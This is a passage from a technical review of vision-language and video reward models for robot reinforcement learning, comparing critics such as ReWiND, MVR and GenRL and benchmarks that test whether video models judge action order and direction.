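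ReWiND was useful despite these flaws. On eight unseen Meta-World tasks, its agents had a success rate of 79% (the average of the middle half of the results), compared with 40% for agents trained with VLC. On a real two-armed robot, an hour of training with ReWiND raised the average success rate on five tasks from 12% to 68%, compared with a rise from 8% to 10% with VLC. In both cases the agents had already trained on demonstrations and also received a reward for success.

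More recent critics combine several of these remedies. *RynnValue* (2026) shuffles the frames in half of its training sequences and includes occasional backward steps in the rest, because a model can otherwise learn a smooth curve from frame positions and ignore failures. *Robometer* (2026) learns from comparisons between attempts as well as from progress labels, so it can use real failures. *Event2Reward* (2026) trains on the stalls, setbacks and recoveries within failed attempts. This makes the labels describe the task state better, but Liang and colleagues' tests suggest that critics still tend to follow the progression of an execution more closely than the task state.

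### How much the critics depend on demonstrations

RoboCLIP can use a demonstration to specify the task. The critics in this section take a sentence instead, and are trained beforehand on demonstrations or other recordings. The table shows each critic's training data in the main experiments.

| Critic | Robot recordings | Source of failures |
|---|---|---|
| LOReL, real robot | 3,000 episodes from a robot's earlier training, with 6,000 descriptions | no separate failures; reversed image pairs |
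| VLC, unseen Meta-World tasks | 40 successes for each of 40 tasks | 1,300 recordings with random actions |
| VLC, Open X-Embodiment | 698,000 captioned recordings | – |
| Adapt2Reward | 560 successes and failures per task, plus human videos | random exploration and near-successes |
| ReWiND | about 5 successes for each of 15 to 20 tasks, plus 356,000 recordings from Open X-Embodiment | rewound successes |
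| SARM, T-shirts | 700 successes for one task | rewound successes |

LOReL depends least on skilled demonstrations. Its recordings came from a robot that was still learning, and people described afterwards what the robot had done. ReWiND needs few demonstrations per task, but some must come from the place where the robot will work. When Zhang and colleagues trained it only on recordings from other robots, its rank correlation on agents' attempts fell from 0.82 to 0.18. VLC's smaller gain with Open X-Embodiment also suggests that recordings from the robot's own setting matter.

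These critics don't need a demonstration of each new task if they generalise well enough. During reinforcement learning, however, VLC still relies on the simulator to detect success, and ReWiND's real robot relies on a person, who also has to reset the scene.

SARM needs more human work for each task because its demonstrations vary so much in length. If progress is measured by elapsed time, a flattened T-shirt can get a label anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8, depending on how long flattening took. Chen and colleagues therefore had people mark where each stage began and ended, and gave each stage a fixed share of the total progress. Slow and fast demonstrations then get the same label at the end of each stage, which makes the labels more consistent but removes information about pace.

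Demonstrations contain plenty of information about how a task is performed, but training on them does little to teach a critic to judge this if all the recordings are competent and none has a lower label for being rough. Chen and colleagues' annotators marked serious mistakes, such as an arm hitting the table hard, but the team excluded those recordings from training, so the critic never learned to score them lower.

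## Teaching movements that no single pose defines

The robot arms in the last section mostly had to leave an object in the right place. Running has no end state, and a runner repeats the same few poses. A single-frame reward therefore gives the agent a reason to freeze in the pose that scores highest. Suppose a stride consists of four poses whose images have similarities of 0.20, 0.24, 0.30 and 0.26 to "a humanoid robot running" (invented numbers). An agent that runs gets an average reward of 0.25 per step, while one that freezes in the third pose gets 0.30.

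A clip of a frozen robot doesn't look like running to a person, so scoring video against text should remove the incentive to freeze in a running pose. Whether it does in practice depends on the video model and on how the reward uses the model's scores.

### Video scores as the only reward

In *Text-Aware Diffusion for Policy Learning*, Luo, He and colleagues (2024) tried ViCLIP, a video model fine-tuned from CLIP, as the only reward for a simulated humanoid and a simulated dog. At every step, ViCLIP compared recent frames, 8 at a time, with "a person walking" or "a dog walking". The dog learned to strike a pose and hold it, which is the failure that video was supposed to prevent. The humanoid took steps, but sideways and with a lopsided posture. On the simulator's measure of walking, the humanoid scored 25.5 and the dog 14.7, compared with 275 and 280 for agents trained on that measure.

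Most of the 25 people who watched the sideways humanoid still agreed that it matched "a person walking". That description doesn't mention direction or posture, so ViCLIP's reward may have been closer to the instruction than the low score suggests.

Luo, He and colleagues had more success with a model that generates videos from text. Their method adds noise to a short window of the agent's frames and has the model predict that noise with and without the sentence describing the movement. The reward is higher when the sentence changes the prediction a lot and makes it more accurate. The humanoid scored 146 and the dog 60, and people preferred the resulting movements to those learned from ViCLIP in 84% and 76% of comparisons.

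*GenRL* (Mazzaglia, Verbelen and colleagues, 2024) compared image and video scores more directly, again without a task reward. Its agents learned from a fixed set of recordings, including some of other agents learning the same tasks. The image score came from SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, and the video score from InternVideo2, which processed the last 8 frames. The table averages the results over three standing tasks and seven walking or running tasks (author's averages). A score of 0 corresponds to random actions and 1 to an expert.

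| Learning method | Standing, image | Standing, video | Moving, image | Moving, video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.14 | 0.39 |
| WM-CLIP | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| TD3+BC | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| IQL | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.33 |

With the first two methods, the video reward helped a lot on moving tasks but little or not at all on standing ones, which is consistent with the single-frame reward encouraging the agent to hold poses. The choice of reward made little difference with the last two methods, perhaps because they keep the agent close to the recorded behavior. However, SigLIP and InternVideo2 differ in more than the number of frames, so part of the gain could come from InternVideo2 being a better network.

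Mazzaglia and colleagues' own method, GenRL, converts the instruction into a short sequence of target states and rewards the agent for matching them in order. It averaged 0.78 on the moving tasks. Its targets tend to move slightly even when the instruction describes something static, which the researchers think somewhat reduced its performance on kitchen tasks.

### How MVR turns clips into a reward

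Multi-View Video Reward Shaping (MVR) adds a video-based bonus to an ordinary task reward. Luo and colleagues designed it so that the agent doesn't need a new video score at every step.

1. After every ninth episode, the simulator renders the episode from one of four cameras, placed at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270° around the robot.
2. ViCLIP scores 64-frame segments of the video against a sentence such as "a humanoid robot running". If each frame is one control step, a segment lasts 1.28 seconds, enough for a few running steps.
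3. A small network learns a function f(s), which estimates how relevant a robot state s is to the sentence. Its output lies between −1 and 1.
4. MVR keeps the ten best-scoring state sequences so far as a reference set.
5. At every step, the agent receives the task reward plus a bonus that depends on how f(s) compares with the reference set.

The third step uses pairs of clips. Let ψ and ψ′ be the video-text scores of two clips, and f̄ and f̄′ the averages of f over their states. With σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), ViCLIP's scores give a probability p that the first clip matches the sentence better, and the network gives its own probability q:

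p = σ(ψ − ψ′), q = σ(f̄ − f̄′).

Training minimises −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q), which is smallest when q = p. If the clips score 0.30 and 0.20, then p is 0.525, and training pushes the difference between the two averages towards 0.10. A perfect fit would therefore reproduce ViCLIP's scores up to a constant (author's derivation), but Luo and colleagues got worse results when they fitted f directly to the scores.

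Camera angle is another problem, because the same movement often scores higher when filmed from the front. MVR therefore adds a second loss, which trains the network to give each state an embedding, so that the average embeddings of two sequences are as similar to each other as ViCLIP's embeddings of the two videos are. This is meant to keep what the views have in common and reduce the influence of any one camera.

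The bonus for state s is

b(s) = the average of log σ(f(s) − f(s′)) over states s′ from the reference set,

and the total reward is the task reward plus w·b(s). The researchers tried weights w of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5 on each task and kept the best.

### A bonus that fades

In their conference slides, Luo and colleagues explain that the bonus fades because an agent might otherwise avoid finishing its task so it can hold a visually appealing pose. They expect the bonus to approach zero once the agent's behavior resembles the reference set.

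The formula doesn't quite do this. If f(s) equals f(s′), the bonus is log ½ = −0.69. Because f stays between −1 and 1, the bonus always lies between −2.13 and −0.13, so it is a penalty that shrinks as the state's relevance rises. Still, in the task of sitting on a movable chair, Luo and colleagues found that the bonus's average size over the last 100 steps of successful episodes fell to about 23% of its value early in training.

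A smaller bonus conflicts less with the task reward, but it can still change which policy is best. The shaping terms γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) from the start of this report don't change the best policy, because they cancel over an episode. MVR's bonus doesn't have that form, and it keeps rewarding states with a higher f.

The reference set may also preserve mistakes. If ViCLIP gives an odd movement an unusually high score, that sequence stays among the ten until enough others score higher.

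### What one state can say about movement

Although f takes a single state, MVR avoids the weakness of a single-frame reward because a robot's state contains more information than an image of the robot. In HumanoidBench (Sferrazza, Huang and colleagues, 2024), the collection of simulated humanoid tasks that MVR uses, the state for walking, running and standing consists of the joints' positions and velocities. An image of a bent knee could come from a run or a held pose, but the velocities distinguish the two.

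Velocities also make some states impossible to hold, since a leg that is swinging forward will be somewhere else at the next step. If f is highest for such states, the agent can collect the bonus only by moving. But f learns this only if ViCLIP scores moving robots above posed ones, and the dog experiment shows that it doesn't always do so. When it doesn't, the incentive to move has to come from the task reward for running.

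Averaging f over a sequence gives the same result whatever order the states are in, as with the averaged frame embeddings earlier in this report. The reward can therefore reflect order only through what each state contains. If the state includes velocities, MVR can distinguish sitting down from standing up, because the joints move in opposite directions. It can't distinguish "wave, then bow" from "bow, then wave" if both sequences contain the same states, even if ViCLIP scores the two clips differently. ViCLIP also does poorly on action order in controlled tests.

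Luo and colleagues also tried a weighted average instead of the plain one. This raised the scores for standing and for sitting on the movable chair but lowered the score for running from 749 to 520. The weights depended only on individual states, so this version couldn't represent order either.

### Results on HumanoidBench

The table gives average returns, out of a maximum of 1,000, and standard deviations over three training runs. Every method received the task reward and used the same learning algorithm, TQC. The RoboCLIP version used ViCLIP instead of S3D. The single-frame reward is a version of VLM-RM, which scores images with CLIP.

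| Task | MVR | Task reward alone | RoboCLIP | Single-frame reward | Success threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 927 ± 2 | 511 ± 299 | 737 ± 195 | 535 ± 355 | 700 |
| Run | 749 ± 57 | 648 ± 187 | 501 ± 180 | 15 ± 1 | 700 |
| Walk on slopes | 735 ± 143 | 515 ± 106 | 494 ± 22 | 163 ± 41 | 700 |
| Climb stairs | 209 ± 166 | 283 ± 121 | 211 ± 56 | 45 ± 4 | 700 |
| Stand | 919 ± 29 | 577 ± 371 | 850 ± 109 | 729 ± 102 | 800 |
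| Sit | 861 ± 19 | 822 ± 101 | 554 ± 245 | 294 ± 65 | 750 |
| Sit, movable chair | 757 ± 109 | 512 ± 155 | 559 ± 192 | 323 ± 46 | 750 |
| Balance, fixed pivot | 300 ± 58 | 257 ± 54 | 216 ± 18 | 654 ± 335 | 800 |
| Balance, moving pivot | 96 ± 11 | 92 ± 11 | 97 ± 18 | 107 ± 25 | 800 |

MVR had the highest average on six of the nine tasks. The task reward alone did best on stairs, and the single-frame reward did best on both balancing tasks, though no method reached the success threshold on any of these three. The single-frame reward also beat the task reward alone on standing, which, like balancing, mostly requires a good pose.

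Results vary widely between runs. MVR's lead over the task reward alone is 417 points for walking, with a standard error of about 173, and 101 points for running, with a standard error of about 113 (author's calculation). Three runs are therefore not enough to establish that MVR improves running. In a separate comparison, Luo and colleagues report 581 ± 210 for MVR on the same running task, below the 648 for the task reward alone.

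The smallest weight, 0.01, worked best for running. At that weight, the bonus can differ by at most 0.02 between any two states, which adds up to at most 20 points over a 1,000-step episode, while the task reward can reach 1 at every step. Such a small bonus could still help early in training, when the robot earns almost no task reward, but the result could easily be due to chance.

The returns also don't show how the robot runs. Sferrazza and colleagues' reward for running multiplies terms for head height, an upright torso, low effort and forward speed, and the speed term reaches its maximum at 5 metres per second. It has no term for alternating the legs, so a robot that hopped at that speed could score as well as one that ran.

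### What the comparisons isolate

The single-frame reward's score of 15 for running looks like the held-pose failure, but it could also mean that the robots fell, since an episode ends when the pelvis drops below 20 centimetres. Luo and colleagues don't describe what these robots did. A preference for held poses also doesn't explain why the same reward did about as well as the task reward alone at walking, or why it did so badly at sitting.

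Besides using images, this baseline differs from MVR in that it fits the scores directly and has no reference set, so its bonus doesn't fade. An ablation comes closer to isolating the effect of video by keeping MVR's procedure but replacing the video scores with CLIP's image scores. Luo and colleagues report that performance fell and that no ablated version was as consistent as the full method, but they show the results only in a chart, without exact values. The ablation also changes the network, as RoboCLIP's did, so it doesn't isolate that effect completely.

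RoboCLIP's lower scores can't come from a lack of video, since this version used ViCLIP, as MVR did. RoboCLIP gives one reward per episode, while MVR gives one at every step. The original RoboCLIP, which used S3D and the PPO algorithm, scored far lower, at 8 for running and 25 for walking. S3D is probably not the cause, because MVR with S3D scored 794 for running. PPO is a more likely cause, since Sferrazza and colleagues also got very low returns with PPO on the walking task.

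MVR's effect also depends on the learning algorithm. With SAC, another standard algorithm, adding MVR lowered the running score from 299 to 280 and the movable-chair score from 264 to 172. With Simba, a stronger algorithm, it raised the running score from 741 to 818 but lowered the standing score from 907 to 815.

Using several cameras helped on some tasks. On the movable chair, MVR scored 757, compared with 452 to 724 using a single camera. For running, however, the 180° camera alone scored 875 ± 6, well above the 749 with all four. Several views are therefore most useful when nobody knows in advance which one is best.

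Luo and colleagues also removed the task reward and trained agents on the video bonus alone. Returns were below 10 on all four tasks tested, including 1.5 for running. They conclude that the video signal can complement a task reward but not replace it. The bonus formula may also explain the failure. Since the bonus is always negative, an agent can reduce its total penalty by ending the episode early. With MVR's discount factor of 0.99, an agent that matches the reference set for a full episode receives a total penalty of about 69, while one that falls within 30 steps receives at most 55 (author's calculation). The agents may have learned to fall, in which case we can learn little from the experiment about whether the scores contained useful information about running.

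### Bad ways to sit

The best evidence that MVR responds to how a robot performs a task comes from the movable chair task. Luo and colleagues compared the task reward with MVR's reward on 20 episodes from an agent trained on the task reward alone. The task reward was high whenever the robot was close to the chair, including when it sat on the chair's leg, leaned against the chair or perched on the edge. MVR gave these postures lower rewards.

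The benchmark's formula helps explain the task reward's mistake. It has terms for the robot's height, position relative to the chair, posture and stillness, but none for resting on the seat, which a sentence about "sitting on a chair" would cover.

However, all three mistakes are in posture, so they are visible in a still image. The case study supports using a vision-language model to catch mistakes that a hand-written reward misses, but it doesn't show that video is necessary.

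In 100 episodes of the same task, ViCLIP's raw score correlated with success at 0.91, and the learned function f at 0.96. Both correlated with the task reward at only about 0.2, so they added information about success that the task reward lacked, at least on this task.

### Smaller gains on Meta-World

Luo and colleagues also tested MVR on ten Meta-World tasks, with five training runs each. The average success rate was 54% for MVR, 51% for RoboCLIP, 47% for the single-frame reward and 44% for the task reward alone. Across 50 runs, the gap between MVR and RoboCLIP is one or two successes. All four methods always succeeded on three of the tasks, so their results could differ only on the other seven.

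RoboCLIP did much better here than in Huey and colleagues' test, probably mainly because it also had the task reward, though the tasks differed too.

In another version, MVR's agents received only a success signal and the video bonus, and they succeeded 51% of the time. This suggests that the bonus can replace a detailed task reward. But this version wasn't compared with the success signal alone, so we don't know how much the bonus contributed.

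### Getting up in stages

No single pose defines getting up from the floor either, but unlike running, it has a beginning and an end. The robot lies, kneels, crouches, rises and stands, and each pose normally appears once. *Subgoals as Compass* (Choi, Jeong and Han, 2026) uses this to build a reward from single frames.

They divided one motion-capture recording of a humanoid getting up into ten ordered stages and took ten example images from each. Given a new image, CLIP estimates the probability of each stage by comparing the image with the examples and with a description of the stage. The reward is

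r = Σₙ wₙ pₙ,

where pₙ is the probability of stage n and the weight wₙ rises from one stage to the next. With three stages weighted 0, 1 and 2, an image with probabilities of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 earns 1.1 (an invented example). A separate check gives no reward to images that are too unlike the examples.

The reward rose steadily as the humanoid got up in images outside the example set, when tested without its check for irrelevant states. But agents trained on the reward never learned to get up. Choi and colleagues blame the difficulty of exploring so many possible movements, and the check, which let through irrelevant states that looked similar to the examples. Their result and MVR's don't show which kind of reward is better, because their policy had to work from camera images, while MVR's received joint positions and velocities along with a task reward.

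The method did work in MiniGrid, a simple grid world, where the agent had to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. With 20 stages and two example images for each, agents succeeded almost every time within a million steps. Agents rewarded only for resembling the final goal didn't learn the task.

People set the order of the stages in advance through the reward's weights. The reward doesn't depend on earlier poses, so a kneeling robot gets the same amount whether it is on its way up or down, and whether or not it went through the earlier stages. This may be acceptable for getting up, because the last stage gives the largest reward and the goal is to stay there. The same design would fail for running, which has no final pose, because the agent would again do best by holding whichever pose had the largest weight.

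## Controlled tests of action and order

Few of the experiments with trained agents isolate the effect of video, because the researchers usually changed the network along with the number of frames. A controlled test keeps the network the same and changes one thing in the clip or caption, such as the verb or the order of the frames. The score can reward that difference only if it changes too, and even then agents may fail to learn from it, as happened with some versions of MineCLIP's reward.

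### Opposite verbs and reversed clips

*PAXION* (Wang, Blume and colleagues, 2023; a different team from the one behind RL-VLM-F) introduced ActionBench, a benchmark built from first-person Ego4D recordings and Something-Something clips. Each question has two options, so guessing is right half the time.

In the antonym test, a model gets a clip of a falling book and must score "book falling like a rock" above "book rising like a rock". In the reversal test, the caption stays the same, and the model must score the original clip above the same clip played backwards. A control test instead changes the object in the caption, for example from a book to a cellphone.

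The table gives the percentage of correct answers for three video-text models, before and after extra training.

| Model | Antonym, Ego4D | Reversal, Ego4D | Antonym, Something-Something | Reversal, Something-Something | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVideo | 58.8 | 46.2 | 51.8 | 48.3 | 51.3 |
| InternVideo, trained | 90.1 | 75.5 | 90.7 | 87.4 | 85.9 |
| CLIP-ViP | 49.3 | 55.0 | 70.2 | 53.6 | 57.0 |
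| CLIP-ViP, trained | 89.3 | 56.9 | 89.3 | 66.0 | 75.4 |
| Singularity | 47.0 | 50.1 | 48.9 | 49.6 | 48.9 |
| Singularity, trained | 83.8 | 58.9 | 82.4 | 68.8 | 73.5 |
| People | 92.0 | 78.0 | 96.0 | 90.0 | 89.0 |

Before the extra training, most results were close to chance. All three models did much better when the object changed, so unfamiliar footage can't fully explain the failures.

For the extra training, Wang and colleagues froze each model and attached a small module that reads its visual features. Ordinary contrastive training on ActionBench's training clips raised InternVideo's average from 51.3% to 67.7%. Adding antonym captions as mismatches, along with a loss for telling reversed clips from originals, raised it to 85.9%. The module has only 0.9% as many parameters as InternVideo, so InternVideo's features must already have contained much of the information needed for the tests,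 and its low initial score came largely from how it was trained.

This explanation fits the other two models less well. After the same training, they chose the right verb 82% to 89% of the time but the right clip only 57% to 69% of the time. A model that can tell falling from rising should also detect when a fall runs backwards. The module may have learned to favor captions that sound as if a person wrote them, because Wang and colleagues generated the antonym captions automatically, and "rising like a rock" is odd English. The reversal test rules out this shortcut because the caption doesn't change, although a model could still pass it by rejecting clips that look unnatural, such as a book rising by itself.

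A model that fails the reversal test could still provide a useful reward for closing a drawer. The episode starts with the drawer open, so the agent can't produce the reversed clip, which starts with the drawer closed. The score only has to rise when the video shows the drawer closed. The failure matters more when an episode's start and end look alike, or when the instruction specifies an order.

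Direction also matters less when the caption names the object. Oyama and colleagues found that when they reversed the clips, CLIP4Clip's transformer version lost about half of its successes on Something-Something queries that don't name the objects, but only about a sixth on queries that do (author's calculation). On the queries that name objects, the model ranked the right video first 48.1% of the time with the original clips, 44.4% with shuffled frames and 39.8% with reversed ones. Robot instructions like "close the drawer" resemble the queries that name objects.

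Some models hardly use frame order on such queries. In *SViTT* (2023), shuffling the frames lowered Singularity's score only from 66.6% to 66.3%. The best version of SViTT, a model that relates image regions across frames at an earlier stage, fell from 69.3% to 65.8%.

### Expecting time to run forwards

More recent models answer questions in text instead of comparing two embeddings, but they still make mistakes on reversed clips. *ArrowGEV* (2026) prompted Qwen2.5-VL-7B to find events such as "opening a door" in reversed videos, where the door closes instead. The model often marked the stretch where the original event had been, as if the door were still opening.

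*What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?* (2026) found a similar bias in six of seven models. When these models answered a question about a reversed clip wrongly, they gave the answer that was right for the original clip 59% to 75% of the time. Random errors would have matched that answer about 37% of the time. A reward model with this bias might credit a robot that did the opposite of the usual action with having done the usual one.

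People also mistake reversed clips for forward ones. In the human data used in *Which Way Does Time Flow?* (2025), ten people watched 360 three-second clips in both directions. They misjudged 39% of the reversed clips but only 9% of the forward ones, and had particular trouble with back-and-forth motion. Some reversed clips look normal, which may be why people scored only 78% on ActionBench's Ego4D reversals. A fair test therefore needs clips in which the direction is visible.

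### Sequences of up to eight actions

ViSTa tests whether models can follow longer sequences of actions. Wybitul and colleagues collected more than 4,000 videos, each showing one to eight actions, from a simulated home, Minecraft and the real world. A model scores each video against several descriptions, and the highest-scoring description is taken as its answer.

The models tested were CLIP, with embeddings averaged over 32 frames; ViCLIP, which takes 8 frames; and GPT-4o, which was given 16. GPT-4o first described the frames and summarised the clip, then rated how well its summary matched each description.

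All three recognised objects well in clips of a single action. CLIP and ViCLIP did worse at telling whether something was on or off, and poorly at checking actions, such as whether someone had heated a banana or only put it in a microwave that was off. They also did better on real videos than on simulated ones, which is a disadvantage when using them to provide rewards in a simulator.

For longer clips, ViSTa includes some problems that test order and some that don't. Each permutation problem contains clips of the same actions in different orders. On these problems, CLIP and ViCLIP scored barely above a baseline that always picks the most common answer. CLIP could not use order, because averaging over frames discards it. ViCLIP's failure is more informative, since its network can encode order and researchers have used it to train simulated humanoids. However, ViCLIP's input was only 8 frames,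 which is one per action in the longest clips.

GPT-4o did much better on short sequences, but its score began to fall after four actions. With eight actions, it scored about half as high as on the shortest sequences. Part of this decline could come from having only two frames per action.

The general problems use one original clip and eight variations, which share its first few actions or none of them. A single frame can be enough to tell the descriptions apart. For example, a frame with a banana in someone's hand distinguishes "open the drawer, then pick up a banana" from "open the drawer, then switch on the lamp". CLIP did well on these problems even with eight actions, and its results improved with more frames and a larger network. Success on a multi-step task is therefore weak evidence that a model follows the steps in order.

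A change of order can also leave traces in individual frames. One of ViSTa's examples compares two sequences:

- put a fork in the sink, turn on the water, pick up the fork
- pick up the fork, put it in the sink, turn on the water

Only the first clip should contain a frame with the fork in someone's hand while the water is running. A model that ignores order could use that frame to tell the two clips apart. ViSTa's simulated clips may contain fewer frames like this because Wybitul and colleagues stitched them together from separate recordings, and the water may be off again in the next recording. A robot acts in one continuous scene, so the order of its actions could be easier to judge.

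In ViSTa, Wybitul and colleagues also standardised the scores for each description across all the clips in a problem, which greatly improved the results. Rewards normally can't be standardised this way, because when a reward is computed from one episode, there is no such set of clips for comparison.

### Shuffled clips from video generators

*IsoVRBench* (Li, He et al., 2026) tests reward models already used to train video generators rather than robots. The models score how good a generated clip looks, how natural its motion is and how well it matches the prompt.

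In the shuffling test, the researchers cut a generated clip into six segments and rearranged them so that none stayed in its original place. The reward model has to score the original above the shuffled version. The test uses 1,000 clips with a lot of motion, since shuffling a nearly static clip would change little.

| Model | Shuffled segments | Frames held to make motion stutter | Clip from a weaker generator |
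|---|---|---|---|
| VideoReward | 60.8% | 71.6% | 77.9% |
| UnifiedReward-2.0-8B | 52.6% | 54.3% | 86.7% |
| PickScore | 45.0% | 54.2% | 89.6% |
| GPT-4.1, prompted as a judge | 58.9% | 64.7% | 85.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, prompted as a judge | 57.1% | 60.8% | 82.6% |
| People | 100% | 93% | 98% |

VideoReward was the best of nine reward models on shuffled clips, and six of the nine were at or below chance. Ties count as wrong, which makes some models look worse than guessing. Excluding ties, the nine models' accuracy ranges from 43% to 61%. People were right on all 45 pairs they judged, so their true accuracy is probably above 90% despite the small sample.

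The low results are surprising because shuffling creates visible jumps where the segments meet, and a model could pass by detecting those jumps alone. The test therefore measures whether a score depends on continuity, a more basic ability than checking that a robot followed an instruction in order. A recording of a robot acting in the wrong order has no such jumps, so a model that passes might still miss the error.

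Increasing the input from four frames to the most each model could take raised accuracy on shuffled clips by an average of only 1.5 percentage points. VideoReward rose from 49.2% to 66.1%, but no other model gained much, and the two prompted judges each got about 6 points worse. Accuracy on stuttering clips rose by an average of 4.4 points. Repeated frames are easier to spot when the model receives more of them, whereas spotting a shuffle may require comparing moments that are far apart.

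Training helped much more. Li and colleagues trained two reward models on 160,000 pairs made with the benchmark's eight kinds of changes, including shuffling. On clips from new prompts, the models recognised 84.9% and 89.5% of the shuffled versions. As in ActionBench, the training and test clips had the same kinds of changes, so these results don't show that the models learned to judge order in general.

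Li and colleagues used the two models as rewards to train a video generator, then tested it on VBench-2.0, which has a category for understanding the order of motions. The generator scored 19.9% in that category before this training, 17.7% after training with one reward model, and 13.8% after training with the other, which was the one that recognised shuffled clips best. With 181 videos, the drop could be due to chance, but there was no sign of improvement.

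The generator's overall score did improve, and people preferred its videos to those from a generator trained with VideoReward. The reward combined visual quality, motion and agreement with the prompt, so the generator could improve without getting better at showing events in order. The shuffling pairs also teach a model to prefer continuous motion, but a continuous video can still show events in the wrong order.

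### Scoring one description at a time

A model may identify the order of events more reliably than it scores descriptions of that order. In *From Knowing to Judging Temporal Relations*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-VL-8B on the order of two events in three formats. The model was right 64% of the time when asked which event came first, and 62% when asked which of two descriptions was correct. When it scored each description separately, it gave the correct one a higher score only 52% of the time. When the incorrect description had a wrong event instead of a wrong order, accuracy was above 90% in all three formats.

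A reward is usually a separate score, as in the third format. The model scores the agent's episode without a second description that would draw attention to the order.

Choi and colleagues split the scores into two parts to find out what went wrong. If s⁺ is the score of the correct description and s⁻ the score of the reordered one, then

b = (s⁺ + s⁻)/2 and δ = s⁺ − s⁻.

The midpoint b is the average score of a video's two descriptions, and the gap δ is how much higher the description with the correct order scores than the one with the wrong order. Across videos, the midpoint varied about twice as much as the gap. Suppose the correct and wrong descriptions score 3.0 and 2.6 for one video, and 1.0 and 0.6 for another (invented numbers). The gap is 0.4 for both videos, but the wrong description of the first scores 1.6 higher than the correct description of the second.

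This could be a serious problem in reinforcement learning, where the instruction stays the same and the score is used to compare different clips. If a clearer view of the drawer and lamp raises the score more than using them in the right order, the agent may learn to provide that view. Choi and colleagues didn't test one instruction on many attempts, so the size of this effect for robots is unknown.

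The table shows how well different judges separated correct descriptions from wrong ones across all videos. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct description scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 50% is chance. The first three columns are for descriptions with the wrong order, and the last is the average over the three datasets for descriptions with the wrong events.

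| Judge | Everyday videos | Activities at home | Simulated collisions | Wrong events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoJudge-7B | 50.5% | 50.4% | 50.0% | 52.5% |
| UnifiedReward-7B | 51.4% | 54.1% | 66.7% | 70.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 56.8% | 71.6% | 86.7% | 86.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 55.5% | 64.6% | 95.1% | 81.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, trained on order | 62.9% | 81.8% | 92.4% | 92.4% |

VideoJudge and UnifiedReward, two models built to evaluate videos or provide rewards, scored near chance on order in most of these tests. Qwen3-VL-8B did well on five-second clips of colliding objects but poorly on everyday videos, which were typically about 40 seconds long. The version that reasons before answering did better on the collisions but no better on the everyday videos.

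For the last row, Choi and colleagues had the model describe short segments of a video, then trained it to score the descriptions higher in the right order than in a wrong one. This needed no manual labelling because the order of the segments was already known. When they trained another copy with random order labels, its accuracy on order fell to 49.7%, but its accuracy on wrong events was still 91.6%. A model can therefore be very good at recognising what happened even if its scores contain no information about the order of events.

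### Questions that don't need order

Many video benchmarks can't reveal this weakness, because a model can answer their questions without knowing the order. *Video-Index* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shuffled the frames in 51 benchmarks and tested Gemini 3.5 Flash and Qwen3-VL-8B. In the median benchmark, accuracy with shuffled frames was 96% of accuracy with ordered frames. A high benchmark score is therefore poor evidence that a model could reward actions for happening in the right order.

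In the same audit, the researchers' simpler shortcuts, such as answering from one frame, had failed on seven of the benchmarks presented as tests of temporal reasoning. Shuffling the frames reduced accuracy by at least a quarter on six of these seven, so the models do use order when the questions require it.

*VIRA-Bench* (2026) found a similarly large effect in videos of online tutoring. Some of its questions are about the order of a tutor's intervention, the student's response and the follow-up. Shuffling the frames without changing the transcript lowered a Gemini model's accuracy on these questions from 56.4% to 32.8%. These results are more encouraging than those of GPT-4o on ViSTa, but they come from multiple-choice questions, and Choi and colleagues' experiment suggests that the same models could do worse when scoring a single description.

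Sadhu and Cooper (2026), in *What Do Verifiable Rewards Teach Video-Language Models About Time?*, asked whether rewarding correct answers teaches a model to use the order of frames. They trained four models with reinforcement learning and tested them with ordered frames, shuffled frames and no frames. One test had 105 questions about simulated collisions, such as what would have happened without one of the objects.

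| Model | Ordered frames | Shuffled frames | No frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 37.1% | 40.0% | 17.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, trained on collision questions | 41.9% | 42.9% | 27.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 16.2% | 20.0% | 4.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, trained on collision questions | 35.2% | 22.9% | 24.8% |

The 8B model improved more without frames than with them. It may have learned which answers are common or how to format them, so its higher score doesn't necessarily mean it understood the videos better. The 4B model gained a 12-point advantage from ordered frames, which suggests that such training can sometimes teach a model to use frame order.

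That result was unusual, because 38 of the 41 confidence intervals for the advantage of ordered frames, across all models, training methods and test sets, included zero. The intervals were typically about 10 points wide, so the study could have missed modest advantages. Sadhu and Cooper also point out that shuffled frames still show the objects and their states. If one frame shows two balls apart and another shows them touching, a model may be able to infer what happened from the frames in any order.

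They also trained some models on tasks that directly require temporal information, such as ordering shuffled clips and telling whether a video runs forwards. After this training, the 8B model scored 42.9% on the collision questions with ordered frames and 40.0% with shuffled ones. This difference is well within the uncertainty, which suggests that training a model to order clips doesn't necessarily make it use frame order in other tasks.

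### Estimating progress from shuffled frames

A score can also depend too much on the order of frames. *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners* (Ma, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) gave Gemini 1.5 Pro the frames of robot videos and asked how complete the task was in each one. When the frames were in order, the estimates rose steadily whether or not the robot succeeded, apparently because the model relied on each frame's position in the sequence.

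Generative Value Learning (GVL) shuffles a video's frames so that their order doesn't reveal progress. The model gets the first frame as a reference, followed by the rest in random order, and estimates what percentage of the task is complete in each. A program then puts the estimates in the frames' original order.

Ma and colleagues evaluate the result with the value-order correlation, or VOC, which is the rank correlation between the estimates and the true order of the frames. It is 1 if the estimates always rise and −1 if they always fall. If a four-frame video gets estimates of 10%, 40%, 30% and 90%, their ranks are 1, 3, 2 and 4, and the VOC is

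1 − 6(0² + 1² + 1² + 0²) / (4 × (4² − 1)) = 0.8.

On videos from one robot dataset, GVL's average VOC was 0.74, but it was −0.08 when the model judged each frame separately. Seeing the frames together therefore helped the model even though it didn't know their order, perhaps because it could compare a half-closed drawer with a closed one.

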